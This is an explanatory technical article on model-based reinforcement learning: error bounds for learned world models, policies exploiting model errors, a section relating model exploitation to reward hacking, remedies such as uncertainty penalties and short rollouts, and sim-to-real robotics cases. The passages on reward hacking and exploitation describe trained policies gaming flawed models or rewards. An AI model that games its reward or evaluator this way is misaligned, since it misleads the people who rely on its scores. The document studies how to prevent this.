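How far can a model's score for a policy be from the truth? The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, gives a limit. Suppose every reward is between 0 and 1. Let $V^\pi$ be the return that policy $\pi$ can expect in reality from some starting state, and let $\hat V^\pi$ be its expected return in the model. In the form that Lobel and Parr (2024) give in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, with a slight change of notation,

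$$\left|V^\pi - \hat V^\pi\right| \;\le\; \frac{\rho}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\rho$ is the largest error in a predicted reward, and $\delta$ is the largest error in the predicted transitions, over all states and actions. The transition error for one action in one state is the amount of probability that would have to move between possible next states to match the true probabilities. If a robot's wheel slips 3% of the time and the model predicts 2%, the error is 0.01.

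Each reward error affects only the step where it occurs, so the total effect of these errors grows in proportion to the horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$ (section 1). A transition error can put the agent in the wrong state and change every later reward. Since transition errors can happen at any step, the upper bound on their total effect grows roughly with the square of the horizon.

With exact rewards and a transition error of 0.01, the score can be wrong by up to 1.1 under the lemma at a horizon of 11 steps, which is a tenth of the maximum return of 11. At 101 steps, the bound is 101, which equals the maximum return, so the lemma gives no useful information.

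Lobel and Parr found a tighter limit. The usual proof lets the model misplace another 1% of the probability at every step, even after the total exceeds 100%. They instead follow the share of the probability on which the model and reality still agree. With a transition error of 0.01, that share is at least 37% after 100 steps. If $h$ is the horizon and the rewards are exact, their limit is

$$\left|V^\pi - \hat V^\pi\right| \;\le\; h - \frac{h}{1+(h-1)\,\delta}$$

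This allows an error of up to 1 at a horizon of 11, and up to 50.5 at a horizon of 101. Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches this limit, so no formula using the same quantities can give a lower one. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that any improvement must come from changing what the model learns to predict well.

Both limits apply to the gap between a single policy's score in the model and its score in reality. If an agent picks the policy that scores best in the model, that policy can fall short of the truly best one by up to twice the limit, because the model may overrate the policy it recommends by the full amount and underrate the truly best policy by the same amount.

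A second version of the lemma, in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), has one term for the model's error and another for how far the policy has moved from the one that collected the data. This version describes the risk in training more directly, because a policy usually has to behave differently from the one that collected the data to improve on it, and the limit on the error in its score loosens as it does.

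### A reversed ranking

An error in a score does no harm if the model still puts the policies in the right order. If a model overrates every policy by 5 points, for example, the best policy in the model is still the best in reality. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) therefore defines model exploitation in terms of rankings. Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's expected return in reality and $\hat J(\pi)$ its expected return in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

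$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat J(\pi') > \hat J(\pi)$$

*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes a maze where one route to the goal takes 7 steps, but the model mistakenly allows a 3-step shortcut through a wall. With the reward and discount from section 1, the 7-step route has a return of 0.74 in the model and the shortcut has a return of 0.90. In the real maze, the 7-step route still has a return of 0.74, but a policy that tries the shortcut stays stuck at the wall and earns no reward.

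The main theorem is that such a pair nearly always exists. Any set of policies that contains an open subset includes a reversed pair, unless every policy scores the same in the model or in reality, or the model and reality rank all the policies in the same order. A policy is a list of probabilities, one for each action in each state. A set contains an open subset if it includes some policy along with every policy that differs from it by small enough changes to those probabilities. One example is the set of all policies that choose at random among the actions, with any probabilities.

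The proof starts with one policy and makes small changes to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are two possible adjustments. In reality, each unit of the first adds 3 points to the return and each unit of the second adds 1. In the model, they add 3 and 2. Removing one unit of the first and adding two of the second therefore lowers the return by 1 point in reality but raises it by 1 point in the model. A small enough step in this direction gives a reversed pair, in which the new policy is worse than the original in reality but better in the model.

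This can be prevented only if, at every policy in the subset, the relative values of all possible changes are the same in the model as in reality. A policy's return is a ratio of two polynomials in its probabilities, so its values on even a small open set determine its values everywhere. If the relative values match throughout such a set, the ranking of all policies must be the same in the model as in reality, which is one of the exceptions.

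The theorem still applies if we consider only policies whose return is within some fixed margin of the best, however small the margin. But if return is measured in the real environment, choosing the wrong policy from that set loses at most the margin.

The VizDoom model at a temperature of 0.10 comes close to one of the exceptions, because it gives nearly every policy a nearly perfect score. A model that gives all policies about the same score may be useless for training, even if it never ranks a worse policy above a better one.

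The definition compares two sets of transition probabilities, so it applies to an inaccurate hand-written simulator as well as to a learned model. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also notes the resemblance to the Lucas critique in economics, which concerns policies based on models of people's past behaviour.

### How many steps ahead are safe?

A tiny reversal may not matter, so the paper also defines a version of exploitation with a tolerance $\varepsilon$. A reversal counts only if the first policy is better by more than $\varepsilon$ in reality and the second is better by more than $\varepsilon$ in the model. With exact rewards between 0 and 1, no such pair exists as long as the horizon is no longer than

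$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

The paper calls this the safe horizon. It follows from Lobel and Parr's limit, because a reversal of that size can happen only if the score of at least one of the two policies is off by more than $\varepsilon$.

With a tolerance of 1, the formula reduces to $1 + 1/\sqrt{\delta}$. A transition error of 0.01 gives a safe horizon of $1 + 10 = 11$ steps. An error of 0.0001 gives $1 + 100 = 101$ steps, so making the model a hundred times as accurate makes the horizon only about nine times as long. At 20 actions a second, the two horizons last about half a second and five seconds.

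The paper gives an example that reaches the limit exactly. An agent receives a reward of 1 for every step it stays on a ledge, and nothing after it falls. One action is safe, and the other has a 1% chance of a fall at each step. The model swaps the two actions, so a policy trained in it picks the risky one. At an effective horizon of 11, always taking the safe action is worth 11 and always taking the risky one is worth 10, so the policy loses 1. At an effective horizon of 101, the same mistake loses half of the maximum return.

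The tenfold figure depends on keeping the tolerance at 1 while the maximum return grows. A tolerance of 1 is 9% of the maximum return at a horizon of 11, but only 1% at a horizon of 101. If the tolerance stays at 9%, the same formula gives a safe horizon of 1,001 steps for an error of 0.0001, so the horizon grows about a hundredfold, as the accuracy does. A fixed tolerance suits a robot that must not have even one serious accident, however long it runs, while a percentage suits a game score.

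### What the theorem doesn't show

The theorem proves that a reversed pair exists, but not that training will find it or that the loss will be large. In *Dream-MPC* (2026), an agent with a learned model had to swing up a pendulum with two joints. Over 30 test episodes, the returns the model predicted were close to the actual ones. The paper suggests this was because the agent planned only a short way ahead and replanned at every step. This is only one task, but it shows that optimising against a learned model doesn't always produce a large gap between predicted and actual returns.

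The size of the transition error is also a poor guide to how much a policy will lose. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives examples with three states and a horizon of 10, some of which came from a computer search for exploitable models. One has a transition error of 0.81 and a largest reversal of 0.66, while another has a smaller error of 0.64 but a largest reversal of 4.35. The formula allows reversals of more than 8.5 in both. A third example has an error of 0.14 and no reversals among the policies the paper compares.

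The guarantee is very strict because it uses the model's largest error over all states and actions. If a model of the maze is perfect except for one missing wall, it predicts the wrong square with certainty when the agent walks into that wall. Its transition error is therefore 1, the largest possible value. With a tolerance of 1, the safe horizon is two steps, even if the wall is in a corner that no sensible route goes near. In a large task, nobody can check every state and action to find the largest error.

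Dreamer 3's discount of 0.997 gives a horizon of about 333 steps. To guarantee a tolerance of 1 at that horizon, the model could misplace no more than about one part in 110,000 of the probability in any situation. Dreamer's policies work in the real task without that guarantee, probably in part because the agent keeps collecting new data there, which exposes many of the errors it has begun to exploit.

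The proofs also assume a finite number of states and actions. A robot's position can vary continuously, and their measure of error isn't useful in that case. If a model predicts one exact position and the robot ends up a tenth of a millimetre away, the model counts as completely wrong because all of the probability is in the wrong place. A guarantee for robots would need a measure that accounts for distance, as the formula for compounding errors does.

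### Is it the model or the reward?

Model exploitation and reward hacking can look alike, since in both a policy scores well in training but doesn't do what its designers wanted. In reward hacking, the stated reward doesn't match the goal, so the policy would behave just as badly in a perfect simulator. Model exploitation can happen even when the reward is right, because the model predicts events that wouldn't happen.

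*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that any case of model exploitation can be rewritten as a case of reward hacking. In the maze, this means keeping the real walls but changing the reward. The new reward is positive for whatever the shortcut policy does more often in the real maze, such as pushing against the wall, and negative for whatever the policy that walks to the goal does more often. The shortcut policy therefore scores higher than the other policy under the new reward but lower under the old one. The paper defines reward hacking as this kind of reversal in ranking.

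The reverse isn't always possible, because some reward hacking doesn't exploit errors in a model. Suppose a machine has two buttons. The designer wants the agent to press the first, but the stated reward is for pressing the second. One policy always presses the first button and another always presses the second. The intended and stated rewards rank these policies in opposite orders, so this is reward hacking. But the result of a press has no effect on later rewards, so an error in predicting that result couldn't change either policy's score.

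The first result is about mathematical form. The invented reward is built to reverse the order of one particular pair of policies, and nobody would write it by accident. The two failures also need different remedies, because a more accurate model would remove the maze's false shortcut but wouldn't fix the wrong button.

The question people are asked when they judge rollouts matters for the same reason. Bhamidipaty and colleagues point out that someone asked which of the two maze routes is better at the task may choose the one through the wall because it is faster. Training on that answer would reinforce the exploit. Someone asked which route is more realistic would reject the one through the wall.

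Running the policy in the real task often shows which failure has occurred. A policy that exploits the model's errors collects less of the stated reward there than the model predicted. The hallucinating NetHack agent in section 2, by contrast, got its credit in the real game, so the problem could be detected only by looking at how the agent had earned its score.

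## What keeps a policy from exploiting its model, and at what price?

A policy can exploit an error in a model only if it reaches the error during training and gains reward from it. Some remedies keep rollouts too short for errors to build up much, some lower the reward where the model's predictions are uncertain, and others correct the model in the states the policy visits. All of them have drawbacks, and the most cautious can stop a policy from outperforming the people or programs that supplied its data.

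### Short rollouts from real states

Errors build up over a rollout, so the simplest remedy is to stop early. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduces MBPO (model-based policy optimization), which does this without shortening the task. MBPO stores the states the agent reaches in the real task, picks one at random, and runs the current policy in the world model for a few steps from there. Thousands of these rollouts can cover a long episode, yet no prediction is more than a few steps from a real observation. Dreamer's 16-step rollouts also start from stored observations.

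The experiments used simulated robots, with a physics simulator as the real environment. On Ant, a four-legged robot, MBPO's score after 300,000 environment steps matched that of SAC, a strong model-free algorithm, after 3 million. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training. Single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit, 200-step rollouts did worse, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to learn from. The model's predicted returns for the Hopper policy were close to the real ones, and across the tasks it tended to underestimate returns.

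The theory was less encouraging, because under a worst-case bound similar to the simulation lemma, the best rollout length was zero, which means not using the model at all. Janner and colleagues then measured how a model's error grows as the policy moves away from the one that collected the data. The error grew more slowly when the model was trained on more data. When the bound uses this measured rate, the best rollout length can be short but above zero.

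When rollouts stop early, the model predicts only the immediate consequences of an action. A learned value estimate has to account for everything later, and it can also be wrong. MBPO needs more computation too, because it updates the policy 20 to 40 times for every environment step. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) extends MBPO by adapting the rollouts to where the model is reliable, which requires a way to estimate reliability.

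### Several models instead of one

The usual estimate comes from an ensemble, a set of networks trained on different random samples of the same data. Their predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful and often differ where data are scarce. Disagreement therefore measures a lack of data rather than chance. For example, nobody can predict the roll of a die, but the probabilities predicted by well-trained networks will agree.

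Two methods from 2018 helped establish the approach. PETS, by Chua and colleagues, plans actions with an ensemble, and ME-TRPO, by Kurutach and colleagues, trains a policy with one. MBPO also uses an ensemble and picks one of its networks at random for each predicted step. This makes it harder for a policy to rely on an error that only one network makes, much as domain randomisation (section 7) keeps a policy from relying on one setting of a simulator.

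A policy can still exploit an ensemble when a network is picked at random for each step. In the maze from section 5, the open route has a return of 0.74 and the false shortcut through the wall has a predicted return of 0.90. If one network in five wrongly predicts a gap in the wall, a push against the wall succeeds one time in five. The policy can keep pushing, so the shortcut's average predicted return is 0.75, slightly better than the open route. If only one network in ten is wrong, the average falls to 0.62, below the open route's return. Using the same network for a whole rollout also removes the policy's incentive to take the shortcut, because the shortcut's average predicted return with five networks is then only 0.18.

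Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, checked whether disagreement follows a model's actual error. Their model of a four-legged robot, ANYmal D, has five sets of output layers on a shared base. It received 32 real observations, covering 0.64 seconds, and then continued from its own predictions. The error and the disagreement among the five predictions grew together.

An ensemble takes more computation than a single network, and agreement among its networks doesn't prove that a prediction is right. Networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake, as the second model did in Bastani and colleagues' refugee example.

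### A penalty on uncertain predictions

A more direct remedy subtracts the uncertainty from the reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

Here $u$ is the estimated uncertainty of the model's prediction, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. (It is unrelated to the $\lambda$ in Dreamer's returns.)

Suppose a robot has to cross a workshop and returns are not discounted. The model predicts a return of 10 for the usual route around a bench, with a total disagreement of 1, and a return of 13 for a shortcut under the bench, with a total disagreement of 4. After the penalty, the routes are worth $10-\lambda$ and $13-4\lambda$, so the robot takes the shortcut if $\lambda$ is below 1 and the usual route if it is above 1. If the robot can also stand still for a return of 6 with no disagreement, it does so once $\lambda$ exceeds 4.

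The penalty is the same whether or not the shortcut works. Avoiding the shortcut leaves the robot 8 points better off if it would really have got stuck and earned 2, but 3 points worse off if the prediction of 13 is right.

*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) introduced this penalty for learning from fixed recordings. It proved that if $u$ is never smaller than the model's true error, and $\lambda$ is large enough, a policy's penalised return in the model never exceeds its real return. The necessary $\lambda$ can be very large. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount of 0.99, it is 99, so a transition error of 0.01 incurs a penalty of 0.99, nearly the largest possible reward.

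In practice nobody knows the true error, so Yu and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ by hand and replaced $u$ with the largest amount of noise that any network in the ensemble predicted. They did not use the disagreement between networks. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that they tried only the noise measure and that later work compared others.

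Li and colleagues, who did use disagreement, found the same three regimes as in the workshop. With $\lambda$ at 0.5 or less, their robot's policy earned high rewards in the model, but the robot collided with things or failed to walk outside it. At 1.0 the robot walked well, and at 2.0 or more it stood in place or barely moved. They also trained a walking policy without a physics simulator, using about an hour of recordings of the physical robot, but the recordings came from a policy that could already walk, and they contained no falls.

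The penalty can also prevent a policy from matching good behaviour in its data. One set of Hopper recordings mixed data from an expert policy and a weaker one. On a scale where an expert scores 100, simple imitation scored 111.9, the model-based learner without a penalty scored 56.0, and MOPO scored 23.7. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) describes this kind of failure as common.

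MOReL, which Kidambi and colleagues published the same year, uses a hard limit instead. It ends a rollout at any step where the uncertainty exceeds a threshold. If one step of the workshop shortcut had a disagreement of 3 and the threshold were 2, MOReL would rule out the shortcut, whatever reward lay beyond that step. With a penalty of $\lambda = 2$, the robot would still take the shortcut if its predicted return were above 16. Yu and colleagues see this as an advantage of the penalty, because a policy can take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states. A hard limit seems safer where one bad step could wreck the machine.

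### Replanning at every step

An agent can also limit the damage by replanning after each action. In *Dream-MPC*, a trained policy proposes five action sequences, each three steps long. The planner adjusts each sequence slightly to raise its predicted return, carries out the first action of the best one, and starts again from the next real observation. Errors in the predicted state therefore have little time to build up.

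On eight tasks with a simulated humanoid, this gave an average score of 874, compared with 428 for the same policy without planning. On the other 16 tasks, planning made little difference. Across all 24 tasks, the method scored 20.5% higher on average than BMPC, which uses the same policy with a planner that samples many more sequences.

Replanning adds computation to every action, about 18 milliseconds in one task on a fast graphics chip. Its results also depend on the policy that makes the proposals. With the weaker policy of the agent TD-MPC2, the method averaged 433 on eight standard control tasks, while TD-MPC2's own planner averaged 657.

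Replanning also doesn't correct the model. An agent that pushes against the maze wall will observe that it hasn't moved, but if the model still predicts a gap there, the agent will plan to push again.

### Correcting the model

The agent can escape the wall if it records the failed push and retrains the model on it. MBPO and Dreamer 3 both do this throughout training, collecting steps with the latest policy, retraining the model, and improving the policy again.

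Results on the Hopper task show how much new data matter. MBPO learned the task from the equivalent of 14 minutes of real-time experience. Yu and colleagues later trained the same algorithm on a million steps recorded by a half-trained policy, without letting it collect more. It scored 4.9 on a scale where an expert scores 100, while simply imitating the recordings scored 29.0.

This remedy requires real experience, including the mistakes. Mistakes are acceptable for a simulated hopper, but some are too dangerous to make just to collect data. Bhamidipaty and colleagues mention a robotaxi that kept driving with a pedestrian trapped underneath, because its software had no model of that situation.

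Their method, *RENEW*, instead has a person look at two predicted outcomes and pick the more realistic one. If the model gives probability $p_1$ to the chosen outcome and $p_2$ to the other, training raises $p_1/(p_1+p_2)$. Most comparisons come from situations where an ensemble's predictions disagree. In 10 by 10 mazes, training on 1,600 comparisons raised the share of correct predictions from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the situations were chosen at random.

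Comparisons carry much less information than recorded transitions. When Bhamidipaty and colleagues trained models from scratch, they needed around a million comparisons to match the accuracy they got from 1,000 recorded transitions. The method therefore makes sense mainly for repairing a model where real data are unavailable.

The evidence for it is also preliminary. A program that knew the true outcomes made all the comparisons, so the experiments don't show how well people would do. Bhamidipaty and colleagues didn't train a policy in the repaired models either. A model that is 97.2% accurate may still have a gap in a wall, and a policy can exploit even a single gap.

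### Can a cautious policy surpass its data?

Penalties and halt states favour actions whose results are well known, and Dreamer 4's penalty for departing from the cloned policy has a similar effect. But doing better than people may require actions nobody has tried. In the 1960s Dick Fosbury began clearing the high-jump bar backwards, and won the 1968 Olympic title that way. A world model trained only on earlier jumpers would have had few if any examples of that movement, so a strong penalty would probably have kept a policy to the older techniques.

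MOPO's main theorem makes the trade-off exact. Let $J(\pi)$ be the real return of a policy $\pi$, and let $U(\pi)$ be the total uncertainty along its rollouts in the model. If $u$ really is an upper limit on the model's error, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \max_\pi\left[J(\pi) - 2\lambda\, U(\pi)\right]$$

The factor of 2 arises because the model may underestimate a good policy's return by up to $\lambda U$, and the penalty then subtracts another $\lambda U$.

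Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and the people in the recordings have a return of 15, with a total uncertainty of 0.5. The theorem then guarantees a return of at least 14. A new technique with a return of 20 and an uncertainty of 3 gives the same guarantee, so it isn't guaranteed to beat the people. If a better model reduced the new technique's uncertainty to 2, the guarantee would rise to 16.

This calculation depends on the model's uncertainty, not the novelty of the action. A policy can safely do something new if the model predicts the outcome well, which can happen in two main ways.

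One way a policy can do better than the recorded behaviour is to recombine parts of it. Suppose one person reaches a doorway in 3 steps and then takes 10 more to reach the goal, while another takes 9 steps to the doorway and 4 after it. Both routes take 13 steps, but the first person's route to the doorway followed by the second person's route to the goal takes only 7. Every step of the new route is in the data, so the penalty for it is small.

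Yu and colleagues tested a harder version, using recordings from programs that were learning to run forwards. They changed the reward so that a two-legged runner also had to jump and a four-legged one had to run at an angle of 30 degrees. The table gives average returns.

| New task | Best recorded episode | Best model-free learner | World model, no penalty | World model with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
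| Jump while running | 1,809 | 1,070 | 2,971 | 4,017 |
| Run at an angle | 2,312 | 2,333 | 14 | 2,531 |

With the penalty, the policy beat every recorded episode in both tasks. Yu and colleagues report that it reached states absent from the recordings, so it did more than recombine parts of recorded episodes. In the second task, the policy trained without a penalty failed almost completely, which suggests that some caution can help a policy go beyond its data.

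These results don't show that a policy can surpass experts, though, because the recorded programs weren't trained to jump or to run at an angle. The Hopper recordings are a closer test because they included an expert at the task itself, and MOPO fell far short of that expert.

The other way is to extend the region where the model is reliable by collecting new data. Janner and colleagues' measurements support this, since models trained on more data were also more accurate for policies somewhat different from the one that had collected it. But a policy that avoids uncertainty won't gather the data that would reduce it. Uncertain situations are therefore worth visiting during real practice, when the new data can improve the model, but not when the policy has to work the first time.

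*Dream-MPC* gives an example of how too little exploration can hurt training. Its planner stays close to the current policy, and agents trained with it from the start ended up somewhat worse on difficult tasks than agents whose planners searched more widely. For one of these tasks, running with a dog-like body, the paper also took the value networks of an agent trained without any planner and used them to evaluate the runs of a much better agent. The networks gave nearly the same low estimate to every run, because they had never been trained on behaviour that good.

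### Optimising against the uncertainty estimate

Both the penalty and the halt state depend on the uncertainty estimate staying informative while a policy is trained against it. There is reason to doubt that it will, because training now favours situations with high predicted reward and low estimated uncertainty, including those where all the networks make the same error and that error raises the predicted reward. The optimizer's curse therefore applies to errors in $u$ as well as errors in the model.

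*Dream-MPC* reports some of the few relevant measurements, taken on the same dog-like robot. It compared the disagreement among the agent's five value networks with their actual error over test episodes. The rank correlation was 0.68 both when the policy acted alone and when a sampling planner chose the actions. It fell to 0.46 with the planner that adjusts actions directly to raise the predicted return.

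The paper's explanation is that this planner runs into fewer model errors because it stays near the policy and replans often. The adjustments may instead favour actions on which the networks agree but are wrong. The measurements don't show which explanation is right. They cover only one task, and they track disagreement about values rather than about the next state.

A poorly scaled penalty can also lower scores. When the researchers added their penalty to TD-MPC2's planner, its average score on the eight humanoid tasks fell from 761 to 166. Nearly all of the loss came from one task, reaching for a point with the left hand, where the score fell from 5,037 to 399. The penalty multiplies the disagreement by the predicted value, so it may have become too large in a task with such high scores. With BMPC, the same penalty lowered the average but raised the score on five of the eight tasks.

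Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that disagreement was a good guide to errors in mazes and puzzles but a noisier guide in two tasks with continuous movement. In those two tasks, with the settings the researchers preferred, choosing comparisons at random repaired the model better than choosing them by disagreement.

A direct test would be to train a policy against the penalty, run it in the real task, and check whether disagreement still predicts the model's errors in the situations the policy reaches. Li and colleagues showed that disagreement tracked the model's errors for their robot, but only on recorded movements, not on those of a policy trained to avoid disagreement. The success at $\lambda = 1.0$ suggests that disagreement still estimated error well enough at that setting, but they could identify 1.0 as the right value only by testing the finished policies outside the model.

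## When does skill learned in a simulator carry over to physical machines?

A policy can exploit errors in a hand-written robot simulator, just as it can in a learned world model, because the simulator never matches the machine exactly. Engineers call this mismatch the reality gap. Sim-to-real transfer, which means training a policy in a simulator and then running it on the physical machine, works only if the gap is small or the policy is robust to it.

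Training on the physical machine would avoid the gap between simulation and reality. But according to *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2019), a complex skill typically takes weeks or months of real-time practice, and a controller may behave chaotically while it learns. The simulator used in the paper ran about a thousand times faster than real time on an ordinary desktop computer.

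### Four minutes of motor data

Hwangbo and colleagues trained policies for an earlier version of ANYmal, the four-legged robot in section 6. Its limbs are rigid parts joined by good bearings, so textbook mechanics predicts their movement well from their masses and dimensions. The design files give those values, but with errors of up to about 20%, because they leave out cables and electronics. The researchers therefore trained each policy on 30 simulated versions of the robot, varying the masses by up to 15% and shifting the joints and centres of mass by up to 2 centimetres. This technique, called domain randomisation, varies a simulator's parameters during training so that the policy works across the range and, researchers hope, on the physical machine.

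The motors were harder to simulate because each one moves its joint through a spring, and every command passes through layers of software that add delays. An earlier set of equations for these motors has nearly a hundred parameters. Hwangbo and colleagues instead trained a small neural network to predict each motor's torque. Recording the legs making simple stepping movements for less than four minutes gave them over a million training samples from the twelve motors. The network is in effect a world model of one component, running inside a conventional simulator that models the rest of the robot.

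The resulting policy walked on the real robot and followed speed commands more accurately than the best existing controller. A second policy, trained to run, reached 1.58 metres a second in the simulator and 1.5 on the real robot, which was 25% above the robot's previous record. A third learned to get up after a fall, and did so from all nine positions the researchers tried, including one nearly upside down.

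Hwangbo and colleagues tested how much the motor network mattered by repeating the training without it, once with ideal motors that respond instantly and once with motor equations they had tuned for more than a week. Neither policy could take a single step on the real robot without falling.

The network also made errors, averaging 0.74 newton-metres on recordings held back from its training and 0.97 on recordings of the finished policies. Such a rise is likely because an optimised policy moves in ways that the original data didn't cover (see Section 5). Here it did little harm. The policies kept working for over three months while engineers changed parts of the robot, at one point fitting a drive with a spring three times as stiff.

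Later work extended the range of movements. In *ANYmal Parkour* (2023), a newer version of the robot used three learned modules to cross an obstacle course, where it climbed onto a platform 0.9 metres high.

### Randomising what nobody can measure

Domain randomisation replaces the return in one simulator with an average over many:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim P}\left[J(\pi,\xi)\right]$$

Here $\xi$ is the simulator's parameters, such as friction and mass, $P$ is the distribution from which training draws them, and $J(\pi,\xi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ with those parameters. A wide distribution is more likely to cover the real machine's parameters, but a policy that has to work across all of it may do poorly on that machine. For example, a walking robot trained on floors ranging from ice to rubber might shuffle even on floors with good grip.

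OpenAI took randomisation much further with a five-fingered robot hand. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019), a standard program worked out the sequence of turns, and the policy had to carry them out with the fingers without dropping the cube. A Rubik's Cube has 26 visible pieces that rub, catch and give slightly, and the researchers calibrated their model of it only roughly.

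The training method, called automatic domain randomisation, starts with a single simulator setting based on measurements of the real hand. From time to time it fixes one parameter at the edge of its current range and tests the policy there. The range widens if the policy does well and narrows if it does badly. By the end of training, gravity in the simulator varied between 6 and 14 metres per second squared (the real value is 9.8), and the cube's mass between 36 and 158 grams.

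The training simulations included many variations, even ones the physical hand was not expected to face, such as weaker gravity, so that no single way of moving would succeed in all of them. The policy also had a memory, so it could use the cube's first movements to identify the variation. In 10,000 simulated trials, its first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later flips, which took about 4 seconds each. When the researchers erased its memory partway through, it slowed down again for a while.

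Akkaya and colleagues measured the effect on transfer with an easier task, turning a plain block to one target position after another. The table gives the average number of targets reached before a failure, with a maximum of 50, in 500 simulated trials and 10 real ones.

| Training | In the simulator | On the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges chosen by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic ranges, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
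| Automatic ranges, longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The first two policies scored nearly the same in the simulator, but one did five times as well as the other on the real hand. As with the VizDoom agent in section 5, a high training score was a poor predictor of performance outside training.

Randomisation mattered even more for the cameras. A network trained on simulated images without randomisation misjudged the cube's orientation by 4 degrees in simulation and by 129 degrees in reality. With randomisation, the errors were 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8 degrees in reality.

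Training for the Rubik's Cube used about 13,000 years of simulated experience. In the test, the hand had to perform a fixed sequence of 43 flips and turns, as hard as solving a thoroughly scrambled cube. The best policy completed the sequence in two of ten trials and got at least halfway in six, but it used a modified cube with sensors that reported the angle of each face. With cameras alone, it got halfway twice and never finished.

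### Fifty seconds of real flight

A simulator provides the exact position and speed of everything in it, which a robot's sensors can't do. Training can use this information without making the policy depend on it, because the critic, which estimates returns, is needed only during training. The critic can therefore receive the exact state while the policy receives only realistic, noisy sensor readings. The exact state can help the critic estimate more accurately whether an action helped. Akkaya and colleagues trained a robot hand this way, and engineers have since used the same technique for a racing drone and a table-tennis robot.

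*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone that raced against three human champions. Swift carries its own camera, motion sensors and computer. Its policy first trained in a simulator for 50 minutes, taking 100 million environment steps. Swift then flew the real track for about 50 seconds while an external system recorded its exact position.

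The researchers compared this record with the simulator's predictions and derived two corrections. The first adjusts the simulated forces. For each simulated state, it finds the five most similar moments in the real flight and adds the acceleration that the simulator failed to predict there. The second reproduces the way Swift's estimate of its own position drifts at high speed. Because this drift is partly random, training uses a different plausible error each time. The researchers then trained the policy for another 20 million steps with both corrections.

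Swift's training used data from real flights rather than domain randomisation, which varies the drone's physical parameters at random. Kaufmann and colleagues compared Swift with a domain-randomised policy in simulated tests. When they made the aerodynamics more realistic or the sensor readings noisier, that policy couldn't complete a single lap, while Swift finished the track. They acknowledge that Swift had an advantage because only it had learned from real flights. When given the same data on sensor errors, the other methods they tested improved but still didn't finish reliably.

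Each race was three laps of a 75-metre track with seven gates. Each pilot had a week to practise on the track.

| Opponent | Title | Races won by Swift |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 2019 Drone Racing League world champion | 5 of 9 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | Two-time MultiGP world cup champion | 4 of 7 |
| Marvin Schaepper | Three-time Swiss champion | 6 of 9 |

Swift won 15 of the 25 races. An equally skilled pilot would win at least that many about one time in five, so the win count alone is weak evidence that Swift is better than its opponents. The lap times are stronger evidence. Swift's best race time was half a second faster than the best human time, and over hundreds of laps it was faster on average and more consistent. Eight of its ten losses came from collisions, half of them with the opponent's drone, which Swift can't detect.

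Swift can also fail when the track looks different from how it did in training, for example because the lighting has changed. It performed at champion level on one track it had learned thoroughly, though the human pilots had also prepared for that track.

### Ace, a table-tennis robot

Table tennis adds an opponent who tries to make each shot hard to return. Sony AI's robot Ace swings a racket on a custom-built arm with eight joints, two of which slide to carry it around the court. Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) reports that Ace learned its strokes by reinforcement learning entirely in simulation, and that the policy then ran on the robot without further training there. The company's *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players* explains that each simulated rally starts from a situation taken from recorded human play. This is one way around the problem, raised in section 1, that simulating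 a contest with people requires realistic opponents as well as accurate physics.

Ace locates the ball 200 times a second using nine ordinary cameras. Three more sensors track the ball through moving mirrors to measure its spin. They register only changes in brightness, so they can respond much faster than a camera that records whole frames. Ace reacts in 20.2 milliseconds, while Sony AI puts the figure for elite human players at about 230 milliseconds. The policy can adjust the swing a thousand times a second while the ball is in the air.

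The policy learned from imperfect sensor readings, with a critic that knew the exact state of the ball. It learned to combine the sensors and anticipate the ball's path without being programmed to do either. The project's leader had doubted that this would work on a physical robot until he saw the results.

Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of Ace's play. In the version that played in April 2025, a separate search procedure found the serves, and Ace drew its strokes from a bank of different policies to vary its play. Peter Stone, Sony AI's chief scientist, says that Ace mostly learned skill in hitting the ball, and that its tactics within a rally and strategy over a match still had room to improve.

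### Which results are peer-reviewed?

The peer-reviewed results come from matches in April 2025. *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players with an Autonomous Robot* (Duerr, El Gheche and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) claims only that Ace is competitive with elite players. Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2026), a press release from the journal's publisher, gives the match details. Ace won three of five matches against elite players, who trained for an average of 20 hours a week and had played for over ten years. It lost both matches against professionals but won one game across the two. Licensed umpires officiated.

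AIhub's *Sony AI table tennis robot outplays elite human players* (2026) reports that in those matches Ace returned over 75% of balls with spins of up to 450 radians per second, or about 72 turns a second. Ace also reacted to balls that clipped the net, which are rare and hard to simulate.

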